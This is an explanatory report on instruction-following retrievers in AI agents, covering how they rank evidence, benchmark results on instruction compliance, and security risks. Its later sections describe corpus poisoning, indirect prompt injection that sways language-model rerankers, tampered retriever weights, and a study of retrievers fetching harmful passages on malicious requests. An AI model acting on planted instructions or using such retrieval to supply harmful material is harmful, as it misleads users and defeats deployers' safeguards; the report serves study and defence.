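# Instruction-Following Retrievers as a Security and Alignment Risk in AI Agents

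## What is an instruction-following retriever, and where does it sit in an agent?

When an AI agent answers questions from a company's files or from the web, a component called the retriever searches the available documents, the corpus, and picks a short list. A language model, the generator, reads only those documents and writes the answer or decides the agent's next action. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

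Most retrievers judge only whether a document is about the topic of the query. An instruction-following retriever is trained to change what counts as relevant according to a natural-language instruction. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) gives ordinary examples, such as a developer who asks about tuning database indexes and wants only the official documentation, and a student who needs photosynthesis explained at a level suitable for a twelve-year-old. A forum post about database indexes can match the developer's topic and still be useless to her because it isn't official documentation.

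The generator cannot use a document that the retriever did not return. Anything that influences which documents the retriever selects therefore influences the answer, often without any sign of this in the answer.

### One query through the pipeline

The retriever's work starts long before the developer types her question. It passes every document in the corpus through a neural network, now often a language model, which returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A program can compare embeddings to compute how similar two texts are. Google's gemini-embedding-2 returns 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google's *Embeddings* documentation. The system stores the documents' embeddings in an index.

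When the question arrives, the retriever encodes it into a vector of the same length. This design is called a bi-encoder because the network encodes queries and documents separately. To add an instruction, the system puts a description of the task in front of the query and encodes the two together, as Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The document vectors, which the system computed earlier, do not change.

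To compare the query vector $q$ with a document vector $d$, the system usually takes their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The numerator is the dot product: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Google scales its default vectors to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the dot product remains. The system then sorts the documents by score and keeps the top k. On a very large corpus it may settle for an approximate search, which is faster and can miss a few of the true nearest vectors.

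The retrieved candidates then go to the reranker, a slower model that reads and reorders them. Alibaba Cloud's *Rerank* page describes a typical workflow: retrieve 50–100 candidates, rerank them, and give the best 5–10 to the language model. Using two stages saves compute, as Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promptriever*. The usual kind of reranker has to process each query together with each document it scores, so a thousand queries over a million documents would take a billion joint readings. The bi-encoder needs only about a million separate encodings, plus dot products that take very little compute. It can therefore search the whole corpus, leaving the reranker to read only the candidates it returns. If it returns 100, the reranker never receives the document ranked 101st, however well that document meets the instruction.

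The generator receives the few documents that are left, together with the question, and writes its answer.

An agent can run this pipeline once or many times. In Databricks' *Instructed Retriever*, a search architecture for company data, retrieval is either a step in a fixed workflow or a tool that the agent calls. The design passes instructions to every stage: the model that writes the search queries, the filters on fields such as date and brand, the reranker and the generator. A phrase like "from last year" becomes a condition on a timestamp. Databricks has deployed the design in a question-answering product, Agent Bricks Knowledge Assistant. A later version, *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever*, adds a small model trained to decide whether the evidence is good enough to stop or another search is worth the time. An instruction may pass through several models before anyone sees an answer, and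 any of them can misinterpret it.

### What an instruction does to the ranking

Two-number embeddings are enough to show the mechanism. Let the developer's plain query, without the remark about official documentation, have the vector (0.8, 0.6). Document A, the forum post, is (0.6, 0.8). Document B, the official manual, is (1, 0). All of these have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine similarity:

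- A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80.

The forum post ranks first. The developer then adds that she wants only official documentation, and a retriever that has learned to use such instructions encodes the longer text as (1, 0). A's score falls to 0.60 and B's rises to 1.00. B now ranks first because the instruction changed the query's vector, while the documents stayed the same.

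How far does the query have to move? In terms of direction, B lies at 0 degrees, A at about 53 and the plain query at about 37. The documents tie when the query is midway between them, at roughly 26.6 degrees. A retriever that turns the query by 9 degrees in response to the instruction still puts the forum post first, and one that turns it by 11 degrees puts the manual first. A half-understood instruction can therefore have no visible effect at all. (Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and one shouldn't expect any single dimension to stand for "official".)

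Retrievers differ in what they can do with instructions. Weller and colleagues use the example of a search for James Cameron's films. A standard retriever matches the question to passages of similar meaning. Instructable retrievers at the time put a generic sentence before the question, such as "retrieve relevant passages", and used the same sentence for every query in a dataset. Weller and colleagues wanted a retriever that accepts conditions specific to one query, such as excluding co-directed films and films made after a certain year. They acknowledge that queries and instructions are hard to separate exactly. An instruction is more specific, states what is or isn't relevant or adds background, and is usually longer.

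Generic training does not teach a retriever to follow detailed instructions. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval models and found that most used such instructions as a source of extra keywords.

### How Promptriever learned to use instructions

Promptriever, the retriever from this work, is built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Its training data start from a version of MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries, that contains about 491,000 of them. Each query comes with one passage that answers it and 30 "hard negatives", wrong passages that a retriever could easily mistake for right ones.

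Retrievers of this type usually learn by contrast. A common form of the training loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{\cos(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where $d^{+}$ is the right passage and the sum runs over the right passage and the wrong ones. The loss shrinks as the right passage pulls ahead of the others. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, was 0.01 for Promptriever. With so low a value, a lead of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a passage's weight by about 2.7, so the loss responds to quite small differences in direction.

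Weller and colleagues first had the language model Llama 3 70B write an instruction for each query. The instructions ranged from a sentence to two paragraphs. Some were written in the voice of a persona, some excluded a kind of document, and some gave background. The passage that answered the query was supposed to still be a correct answer to it with the instruction added. Using a model to check this, the team found that roughly 15% of the instructions broke the rule, and in those cases they replaced the passage with a newly written one.

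A model can still ignore the instruction and retrieve the right passage if that passage is also the right one for the query alone. To prevent this, the team added "instruction negatives", which are passages that fit the query but violate the instruction. For example, one query is about which type of volcanic eruption nobody has seen, and its instruction requires a specific type of volcano and information about how it forms. A passage on volcanoes under glaciers meets both requirements. A passage on eruptions and climate fits the query because it mentions in passing that some eruptions have gone unwitnessed, but it doesn't meet the instruction's requirements.

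GPT-4o wrote three such negatives for each query and instruction, along with one passage that satisfied both. In early tests only about two in three negatives came out as intended, so the checking model filtered them. Four human annotators then judged a sample. They agreed with one another 75% of the time (32 items) and with the checking model 84% of the time (64 items). The samples are small, but the 75% agreement suggests that people also find it hard to tell when a passage breaks an instruction.

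The negatives made the retriever more sensitive to instructions. On FollowIR's measure of this sensitivity, where 0 means no reaction and 100 means perfect compliance, an otherwise similar retriever trained without instructions scored −3.1, one trained with instructions scored +5.7, and one trained with both instructions and the negatives scored +8.8. The loophole was real but narrower than the team's argument implies, because training with instructions alone also raised the score. The final Promptriever, trained on twice as much data, reached +11.2. On ordinary search without any prompt, it did about as well as the retriever trained without instructions.

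The recipe teaches a retriever that a few added words can make an on-topic document irrelevant. It includes no examples of instructions the retriever should refuse.

### Four ways for a language model to rerank

A language model can also do the reranking, often with just a suitable prompt and no task-specific training. *SPD* (2026) sorts the prompting methods into pointwise, pairwise, setwise and listwise families, which differ in how many candidates the model is given at once.

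| Method | Candidates per call | What the model returns | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One | A relevance score | 100 |
| Pairwise | Two | The better of the two | 4,950 for every possible pair; fewer with a sorting algorithm |
| Setwise | A small set | The best of the set | Fewer than pairwise sorting, since one call replaces several comparisons |
| Listwise | As many as fit | An ordering | About 10 per pass, if the window advances by 10 |

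The pointwise method prompts a model to say whether a passage answers the query and uses the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. Newer versions have the model grade the passage against a written rubric, for example from 0 to 3. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) reports that this works considerably better. *SPD* describes the pairwise method as the most effective of the training-free families, but also as requiring the most computation.

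In setwise reranking, a model picks the best passage from each small group, and a sorting algorithm uses these picks to build the final order. Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, made this faster by using the candidates' initial ranking. They put the passage with the highest initial rank first in each group and told the model to choose it when the choice was unclear. Together with a sorting method that skips candidates unlikely to rank highly, this cut query time by 31%.

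In a listwise prompt, the model gets a numbered list of passages and returns the numbers in ranked order. Some models can't fit a long list in their input, so the system slides a window over the candidates and may make several passes.

Instructions make the choice of method matter more. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq argue that a listwise prompt has no explicit way for a failed condition to rule out a document. Their own reranker makes almost all of its judgements on one document at a time. It splits the instruction into one question about the topic and one about each condition, then multiplies the resulting probabilities. Suppose the forum post gets 0.95 for topic and 0.05 for being official documentation, while the manual gets 0.80 and 0.90. The post's final score is about 0.05 and the manual's is 0.72.

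For security, the important difference is which texts share a context. If we add a document C to the earlier example, written so that its embedding exactly matches the developer's plain query, (0.8, 0.6), C scores 1.00 and ranks first. A still scores 0.96 and B still scores 0.80, because a bi-encoder encodes C on its own and C's text can change only C's vector. C can therefore displace a rival only by outscoring it. If the developer adds her instruction, C drops to 0.80 and the manual ranks above it.

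A document can influence a pointwise reranker somewhat more, because its text is in the same prompt as the query and the instruction and can affect how the model reads them. But the model scores each candidate in a separate call, so text planted in one document cannot change the scores of the others. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes this separation as a drawback because pointwise methods cannot use the other candidates as context.

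Pairwise, setwise and listwise rerankers compare candidates with one another, so they don't keep documents isolated. When the model judges documents A and B, its input can also include the text of document C. That text could change whether A or B ranks higher, although it could not change their vectors. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which text inserted into documents misled language models that were judging relevance.

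### Products in use in 2026

Several companies now sell retrieval models that accept instructions. How much an instruction can express varies from one to the next.

Google offers the narrowest version. It recommends starting gemini-embedding-2 queries with a short prefix that names the type of task, such as question answering, fact checking or code retrieval. Alibaba Cloud gives its qwen3-rerank model a separate parameter for an instruction. By default, the model looks for passages that answer the question. An instruction to look for similar meaning instead lets it match a question about changing a password with one about having forgotten it. Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes models that anyone can download, and lists all of its Qwen3 embedding models and rerankers as "Instruction Aware".

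Contextual AI's reranker gives users the most freedom in how they state conditions. According to its *Rerank* documentation, users can write instructions in a free-text field, and the model ranks documents by relevance first and by those instructions second. The example instruction is to put internal sales documents ahead of market analysis and give more weight to recent material. The company tested the model on instructions about recency, document type, source and metadata, and says it can generalise to others.

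According to Voyage AI's *Rerankers* page, developers using its rerank-2.5 model instead write the instruction in the same string as the query, directly before or after it. This is convenient, but no separate field marks which words are the user's question and which are the rules for answering it. The model has a large potential audience because developers can now call Voyage's rerankers from inside queries to MongoDB's Atlas database. MongoDB's *Now in Public Preview* (2026), which announced the feature in July, lists AI agents among the intended uses.

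### Where the choice of evidence can go wrong

Retriever misalignment occurs when a retriever selects evidence by a standard other than the one the user or deployer intended. For example, a retriever that returns a forum post when the developer asked for official documentation is misaligned, even if nobody has attacked it. The instruction, the text of the documents or the retriever's weights can each cause it to use the wrong standard.

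The instruction changes the query vector. Users write instructions, developers build them into products, and agents compose them at run time, sometimes from text they have just read. The retriever may misinterpret an instruction, or it may follow one correctly and return something harmful because the instruction specified it.

A document's text determines its own vector, and the reranker and the generator later read the same text. Supplying that text can be easy, since anyone who can edit a shared wiki or publish a page that the system indexes can do it. An attacker can use this access for corpus poisoning or indirect prompt injection. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that a retriever selects what the attacker wants. Indirect prompt injection is text, planted in outside content, that a language model treats as an instruction. Corpus poisoning can work without any instructions,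 because the retriever may rank a false but well-matched passage highly and the generator may then treat it as true.

In a system with a plain bi-encoder, an attacker who wants to give instructions to the generator must first get a document retrieved by making it similar to the query, and then get the generator to follow the instructions in it. A reranker built on a language model reads the planted text while deciding which documents to select, so an injection can itself poison the retrieval results.

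The weights are the numbers a retriever learns in training, and they determine where it places every text. Someone who tampers with them, through the training data or by altering the file that a deployer downloads, can change how the retriever treats any query or document without editing either. In the example, the forum post could still come first even if the developer's instruction were correct and the manual intact. This attack requires deeper access than planting a document, but it doesn't depend on what anyone writes later.

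Two measures recur in studies of these failures. The first, nDCG@10, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results place relevant documents first. Each relevant document earns credit that shrinks with its rank $i$,

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is the relevance grade of the document at that rank. Dividing by the best total possible for the query gives nDCG@10. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 below that. Many papers multiply by 100. Because researchers average the score over all queries, it says little about targeted attacks: an attack that takes one query in a thousand from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.001.

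The other measure, attack success rate, is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal, which differs from study to study. If a planted document reaches the retriever's top ten in 60 of 100 trials, gets past the reranker to the generator in 30, and changes the answer in 12, a paper could correctly report the attack's success rate as 60%, 30% or 12%, depending on its stated goal.

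## How reliably do retrievers follow the instructions they are given?

An agent can ask for one kind of evidence, receive another and continue without detecting the mismatch, even when nobody is attacking it. Standard search metrics don't reliably show how often this happens, because a retriever can ignore an instruction completely and still rank on-topic documents first.

### Changing the instruction and watching the ranking

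FollowIR, the benchmark by Weller and colleagues, deals with this by running each query under two different instructions. Its queries come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. For each query, TREC's organisers write a paragraph telling professional assessors what counts as relevant. One query asks for positive accomplishments of the Hubble telescope, and its paragraph rules out documents that only discuss the telescope's problems.

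Two expert annotators added conditions to these paragraphs until roughly half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. Because they only narrowed the definition of relevance, no new document could become relevant, so they had to re-judge dozens of documents per query instead of thousands. The benchmark has 104 queries over three news collections.

A model ranks the same candidates under the original instruction and under the narrower one. The documents that have stopped being relevant ought to fall, and a measure called p-MRR scores how far each of them does:

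$$\text{p-MRR}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{RR_{og}}{RR_{new}}-1 & \text{if } R_{og}>R_{new}\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{RR_{new}}{RR_{og}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_{og}$ is the document's rank under the original instruction, $R_{new}$ is its rank under the new one, and $RR$ is the reciprocal of the rank. A document that drops from rank 1 to rank 4 scores 1 − (1/4)/1 = +0.75. One that should have fallen but climbs from rank 4 to rank 1 scores (1/4)/1 − 1 = −0.75. The benchmark averages these scores within each query and then across queries, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

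p-MRR gives more weight to moves near the top of the ranking. A fall from rank 1 to 2 scores 0.5, and a fall from 99 to 100 scores 0.01. The metric doesn't measure whether a document leaves the shortlist. The document that dropped from 1 to 4 would still reach a generator that takes the top five. A drop from 100 to 400 also scores +0.75, although that document would never have reached the generator.

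Most retrievers scored close to zero or below it. OpenAI's large embedding model got −2.7 and Google's Gecko +2.3. A negative score means documents tended to rise in the ranking after the instruction ruled them out. To find out why, Weller and colleagues gave the models the full instruction, a short version or only its keywords. Models that did badly with the full text did better with the keywords alone. This fits the negative scores, because an instruction to leave out the telescope's repairs contains the word "repairs", and a model that matches keywords will fetch documents about repairs.

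Promptriever's score of +11.2 was a large improvement for its time. Weller and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was 14.3 points higher than the score of a similar retriever trained without instructions, and the best among the embedding-based retrievers they compared. It is still small on a scale that runs to 100. A single document scores about the same by dropping from eighth place to ninth, although an average can hide larger moves in both directions.

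### Requests from finance, science, law and healthcare

*IFIR* (Song, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 retrievers on 2,426 queries from four expert fields, most of them at three levels of detail. In finance, the simplest instruction asks for advice on a question. The next adds the user's age, job and finances, and the most detailed adds a goal, such as keeping a 40-year-old accountant's taxes low while they run a side business. The scientific queries can ask for evidence that supports a claim or contradicts it. Some legal queries ask for earlier cases that favour one side, and some medical ones ask for clinical trials that suit a patient's disease, genes, age and treatment history. GPT-4o drafted most of the instructions, and experts in each field reviewed them.

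Song and colleagues scored relevance with nDCG@20, which works like nDCG@10 but counts the top 20 results. For instruction-following they introduced INSTFOL. A language model grades how well the top 20 passages meet the instruction, once when the retriever received the instruction ($S_{inst}$) and once when it received only the query ($S_q$). The score is

$$\text{INSTFOL}=\frac{S_{inst}-S_q}{3-S_q}$$

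and the table multiplies it by 100. GritLM and Promptriever are both retrievers with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | GritLM nDCG@20 | GritLM INSTFOL | Promptriever nDCG@20 | Promptriever INSTFOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: personal advice | 0.63 | 3.1 | 0.22 | 9.0 |
| Science: evidence for claims | 0.63 | −0.1 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| Science: nutrition and medicine | 0.70 | 15.1 | 0.60 | 18.2 |
| Law: similar cases | 0.10 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.3 |
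| Law: cases to cite | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Healthcare: clinical trials | 0.57 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 13.3 |
| Healthcare: patient cases | 0.42 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 7.1 |

Promptriever responded to instructions more than any other model, with an average INSTFOL of 8.0. Its average nDCG@20 was only 0.32, slightly below the 0.34 of BM25, an old method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. GritLM reached 0.51. INSTFOL compares each retriever with itself, which may partly explain Promptriever's high score, since a model that starts from poor results can improve easily. A deployer who picks a retriever for its instruction score alone could end up with worse evidence.

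No retriever scored above 0.11 at finding similar legal cases. Some legal queries are longer than 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), while developers typically train retrievers on at most 512. Scores generally fell as instructions became more detailed. In some datasets, though, retrievers scored higher with the most detailed instructions than with the middle level, which Song and colleagues attribute to the extra hints in the longer text.

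### When the corpus contains the question

*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) examined how instructions change a query's embedding, testing eight embedding models with about 50 instructions that were relevant to the task, meant for a different task or made of random keystrokes. On a set of science questions, a random-keystroke instruction was among the highest-scoring instructions for one of the best models. In seven of the eight models, the instructions that changed the query's embedding least tended to score highest. A retriever can therefore score well on standard tests of this kind while barely responding to its instructions.

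The team then made the test harder by adding a paraphrase of each query, as a distractor, to the texts that the model searched. If the instruction is to retrieve the answer to a question, a reworded copy of the question is the wrong result, but few other texts would be as similar to the query. In the earlier two-number example, a paraphrase of the developer's question would have almost the same vector as her plain query, (0.8, 0.6), and the model would retrieve it unless the instruction turned the query's vector well away from that direction.

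With distractors present, six of the eight models ranked the right answer first on less than 1% of the science questions, even with the best instruction for each model. Without distractors, they did so on only 2–15%. Translation gives a clearer contrast. When the texts included an English paraphrase of the sentence, two models still found its translation more than 95% of the time in their best language, while the other six dropped from at least 72% to between 25% and 67%.

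Myntti and colleagues suspected the training data. The wrong passages in contrastive training are nearly always other candidate answers, so the model rarely has to learn that a restated question isn't an answer. The team therefore fine-tuned a small Qwen3 embedding model and used a paraphrase as one of the wrong texts in half of the training examples. The results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, were:

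| Texts added to the corpus | Right passage first, before | Right passage first, after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paraphrases of the queries | 1.4% | 47.0% |

Fine-tuning on the same data without the paraphrases brought no such improvement, so the distractors themselves made the difference.

The 1.4% comes from a stress test. Forums and FAQ pages contain restated questions, but few corpora contain one for every query. Even before fine-tuning, the right passage was in the top five 77.8% of the time, so a generator given the top five passages would usually have received it.

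### The same words in the opposite direction

Some instructions differ only in who did what to whom, or in what caused what. An online retailer's agent might search for a report that late courier handoffs caused refund requests, and get one saying that the refund requests caused the late handoffs. Both reports mention the same things, so a retriever cannot tell them apart by topic or vocabulary.

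*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests retrievers with instructions that ask for opposite relations. Each item has one query, two documents and four instructions, with two wordings for each relation. A retriever passes an item only if it prefers the right document under all four instructions, which random guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time. For comparison, the test also includes items that change a visible attribute, such as the intended audience, and items that swap which feature to include and which to exclude.

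Seven retrievers averaged 98.6% on attributes and 92.3% on include-exclude swaps, but 1.5% on reversed relations. With more natural wording, the averages were 94.3%, 67.9% and 8.4%. A retriever can score below chance if it always prefers the same document. It is then right when the instruction asks for that document and wrong when the direction reverses, so it gets about half of the individual choices right but never passes an item.

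Suppose a retriever ranks the same two documents for two requests, where the first document is right for one request and the second is right for the other. Let $b$ be the retriever's average preference for the first document across both requests, and let $r$ be how far the instruction shifts the scores towards the right document. The right document then leads by $r+b$ in the first request and by $r-b$ in the second, so the retriever gets both right only if $r>|b|$. With $b=0.03$ and $r=0.02$, the leads are +0.05 and −0.01, so the second request fails even though the instruction shifted the scores in the right direction. In the four retrievers that Wu and Zhang analysed on natural wording, the shift was large enough in 13.5–32.5% of cases. In another 45.5–58.5%, it was in the right direction but too small.

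Promptriever had the highest p-MRR of the six retrievers for which Wu and Zhang list both scores. It passed every include-exclude item, but none of the reversed relations in the templated set and 1% of those in the natural set. Wu and Zhang also cite *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani, 2026), which found that retrievers that produce better rankings aren't necessarily more sensitive to instructions.

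Reading the query and document together helps. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker passed 29% of the templated items and 47% of the natural ones. Training helps more. Wu and Zhang fine-tuned an embedding model of the same size on five kinds of relation, such as cause or order in time, and tested it on a sixth. Averaged over all six held-out relations, it passed 92.5% of the templated items and 70.1% of the natural ones. A smaller model passed only 35.7% and 13.5%. The weakness therefore looks more like a lack of training than a fixed limit of embeddings, at least for larger models.

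### How-to questions and small changes of wording

Other failures are specific to one model. Li and colleagues (April 2026) sorted queries by type and estimated each retriever's nDCG@10 (times 100) for every type, adjusting for the difficulty of the datasets. On "instruction" queries, ReasonEmbed, a retriever built for questions that need reasoning, scored 0.2, while BM25 scored 26.2. Two other reasoning-oriented retrievers, ReasonIR and DIVER, scored 30.8 and 38.8, so training for reasoning doesn't always cause the problem.

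The label "instruction" is misleading here because it refers to how-to questions. The result therefore shows a weakness on one kind of question and does not measure whether a retriever follows conditions. The 0.2 is also a statistical estimate, and ReasonEmbed's average was at least 12.9 on each of the 30 datasets. Li and colleagues could not determine the cause.

All the neural retrievers were also sensitive to wording. On MS MARCO, whose queries average six words, replacing one word with a synonym lowered nDCG@10 by 22–27%. An agent that rephrases a user's request before searching can therefore miss relevant evidence, even if the rephrasing keeps the meaning.

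### Exclusions, and what they imply for safety

Many safety rules for evidence are exclusions, such as "no unverified sources". *Beyond Content Relevance* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions about six document attributes, including source, and then reversed each instruction to ask for documents without the attribute. For GritLM, the document with the attribute had an average rank of 14.4 under the plain query and 5.8 when the instruction asked for the attribute. When the instruction excluded the attribute, the document should have ranked lower than under the plain query, but it ranked higher, at 8.9 on average.

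The paper's strict measure requires a document to rise in the ranking under an instruction and fall under the reverse instruction. GritLM did best of the embedding-based retrievers, passing on 6.9% of queries, while GPT-4o as a reranker passed on 32.1%. The measure is somewhat harsh because a document that already ranks first can't rise.

In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) tested queries that exclude a topic or entity, such as a request for one airport's location that asks the system not to mention another airport. Across 3,452 queries, four embedding models placed the excluded document in the top five 73–89% of the time. They also placed the right document there about 94% of the time, so the generator would often have received both. Subtracting a fraction of each document's similarity to the excluded topic from its score reduced the violations to 39–54%, with almost no loss of right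 answers.

Retrievers scored 92.3% on Wu and Zhang's include-exclude items, which seems to conflict with these results. But those items only require the right document to rank above the wrong one, and an excluded document in second place still reaches the generator. Their templated documents also state outright what they include and exclude, which gives the retriever text to match.

None of these studies reports a result for "no unverified sources", so we can only infer how reliably retrievers follow it. They probably follow it less reliably than instructions to exclude a topic. Documents about an excluded airport mention it by name, but the text of an unverified page seldom shows that it is unverified. A retriever that uses only the text therefore has little information for applying the rule, even if it interprets the rule perfectly.

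Weak instruction-following should also limit deliberate steering, though this too is an inference. An attacker who can change an agent's search instructions but not its documents can't count on the retriever to apply a subtle condition. But retrievers follow instructions about what to fetch much better than instructions about what to leave out. Their weakness therefore does little to hinder an attacker who names the material he wants, and it may remove most of the effect of a deployer's written exclusions.

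## Will a retriever fetch harmful material on request?

A retriever's skill at finding what users describe becomes a problem when a user is malicious. The user can search for harmful material just by describing it, without planting a document or tampering with a model. Returning that material violates the deployer's intentions, even though the user asked for it.

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested retrievers on 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test chat models. Most of the retrievers found the right harmful passage for at least half of the requests. Safety-trained chat models refuse nearly all of these requests when a user states them plainly, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such test sets.

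### What six retrievers returned

Real examples of harmful documents are hard to collect, so the team had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with weak safeguards, write one document for each request. The requests cover cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities. The team checked the documents with LlamaGuard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, cut them into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens, and mixed these with Wikipedia passages to form the corpus.

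A retriever scored a hit when it returned a passage written for that request. For comparison, the team tested the retrievers on harmless questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which can be answered from Wikipedia passages. DPR and Contriever are older, smaller retrievers, and the other four were built from large language models.

| Retriever | Right harmful passage first | Right harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Natural Questions: right passage first | TriviaQA: right passage first |
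|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 34.42% | 43.08% | 44.52% | 53.12% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 71.92% | 90.77% | 40.58% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 81.92% | 99.04% | 50.91% | 66.62% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 78.46% | 97.50% | 59.61% | 72.29% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 78.08% | 99.42% | 50.22% | 66.83% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 78.46% | 93.85% | 62.66% | 74.65% |

For about 38% of the requests, LLM2Vec's top result was a harmful passage that Mistral had written for a different request. Some of these passages may have been nearly as useful to the user, because many AdvBench requests are similar, including 24 about the same kind of weapon. In the weapons and drugs category, Promptriever ranked the right passage first for only 28% of requests but in the top five for 69%, as we would expect if near-duplicates often ranked above it. So the accuracy figures probably understate how often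 a user would have found something on their topic.

The team did not test whether the passages were accurate or would have helped anyone, so a hit doesn't show either. The passages came from a model that anyone can download, and a user who can run it doesn't need a retriever to get such text. The retriever adds more danger when the corpus holds something the user can't easily get elsewhere. BehnamGhader and colleagues mention searching leaked messages for personal addresses, but they left personal information out of their experiments.

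This experiment provides little evidence about instruction-following, even though the paper's title is about instruction-following retrievers. The requests don't include detailed conditions, and Contriever, which does not follow instructions, ranked the right passage first slightly more often than Promptriever did. The paper states that all four retrievers based on language models beat both older ones on the harmful requests, which is true for the top five results but not for first place.

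BehnamGhader and colleagues also report that success on harmful requests correlates strongly with success on harmless questions, which would mean it comes from general retrieval skill. That is probably broadly right, but the correlation isn't very strong. The first-place figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.5 for Natural Questions and 0.7 for TriviaQA, and both values fall below 0.4 without DPR. DPR is an exception to the pattern, since it beat Contriever on Natural Questions but found the right harmful passage less than a third as often. One possible reason is that its developers trained it to match questions with answers, while most AdvBench requests are commands.

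The team's main caveat is that retrievers may favour text written by language models. Later work makes this more plausible. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently made retrievers favour model-written text. Promptriever's training data come from MS MARCO, and the team used a version of Contriever fine-tuned on that dataset.

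The bias would matter most for the column that counts any harmful passage. A model wrote all the harmful passages, while the Wikipedia passages were written by people and date from 2018, so a retriever could rank the harmful ones higher partly because of their style. Style helps much less in picking the right harmful passage, since the same model wrote them all. The figures for the right passage are therefore more reliable, although they too would fall if the retriever had no bias against human-written passages.

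### Why safety training did not carry over

LLM2Vec and Promptriever both started from language models with safety training (the Promptriever tested was a newer version based on Llama 3.1). On average, the two ranked the correct harmful passage first for 55.3% of requests. The average was 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, whose underlying models had no safety training, according to the paper. The four retrievers differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows no sign that safety training in the underlying model makes a retriever less likely to fetch harmful material.

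The main reason is probably the form of the output. Safety training changes which words a chat model is likely to produce, so that a harmful request leads to a refusal. A bi-encoder produces an embedding instead of words, and the search then returns

$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\,\cos(q,d)$$

the document with the highest similarity to the query. Every query has a highest-scoring document, however harmful the query is, and nothing in this formula corresponds to declining.

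The embedding might still contain information about harm that the underlying model learned in safety training. But this could make matters worse. Suppose a request has the vector (1, 0) and two passages, one harmful and one harmless, both have the vector (0.8, 0.6). Both score 0.80. Now let the network add a third number to each vector, 1 for harmful texts and 0 for the rest. If the request is harmful, it becomes (1, 0, 1), and the scores are:

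- harmful passage (0.8, 0.6, 1): 1.8 / 2 = 0.90
- harmless passage (0.8, 0.6, 0): 0.8 / √2 ≈ 0.57

The retriever now ranks the harmful passage first because it has detected the harm. To reverse this, developers would have to train it to move harmful requests away from harmful passages. Promptriever's training data include no examples that teach this.

A minimum score wouldn't solve the problem either. It would let the system return nothing, but the score measures how well a document matches the request, not whether it is safe. In BehnamGhader and colleagues' illustration of a weapons request, two harmful passages score 0.67 and 0.64, while a general description of the weapon scores 0.46. Raising the minimum would remove the harmless passage first.

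Retrieval training may also have erased some of the safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that later fine-tuning can make chat models easier to misuse even when the new data are entirely benign, especially when they resemble the safety-training data. None of these studies measured how much of the loss of safety in retrievers comes from erased safety training and how much from having no way to refuse. The second cause would be enough by itself, because a model whose safety training survived perfectly would still return a ranking.

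BehnamGhader and colleagues want developers to build retrievers that can't carry out malicious requests but still work well on ordinary ones. The retriever may not be the right place to decide which requests are malicious, though. A content moderator and a criminal may type the same query, and its embedding contains no information about who sent it. A deployer who knows the users can instead filter queries or documents outside the retriever.

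### Do detailed instructions make retrievers more dangerous?

The team's second experiment comes closer to testing instruction-following. They chose 50 varied AdvBench requests and had a language model write ten passages answering each one in different ways. A model then wrote a more detailed query for each passage, describing its particular features. The team added the 500 passages to the corpus and checked where Promptriever ranked them.

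The matching passage had an average rank of 2.09, where zero is the top rank, so about two passages typically came ahead of it. The other nine passages for the same request averaged roughly 10.6. Promptriever could therefore usually distinguish the passage the user had specified from others on the same harmful topic.

BehnamGhader and colleagues report this test only for Promptriever. For the 24 requests about one type of weapon, their appendix also compares detailed queries with the original short ones. This comparison shows that the extra detail helped to single out the right passage, but without a second retriever it can't show that training on instructions made the detail useful.

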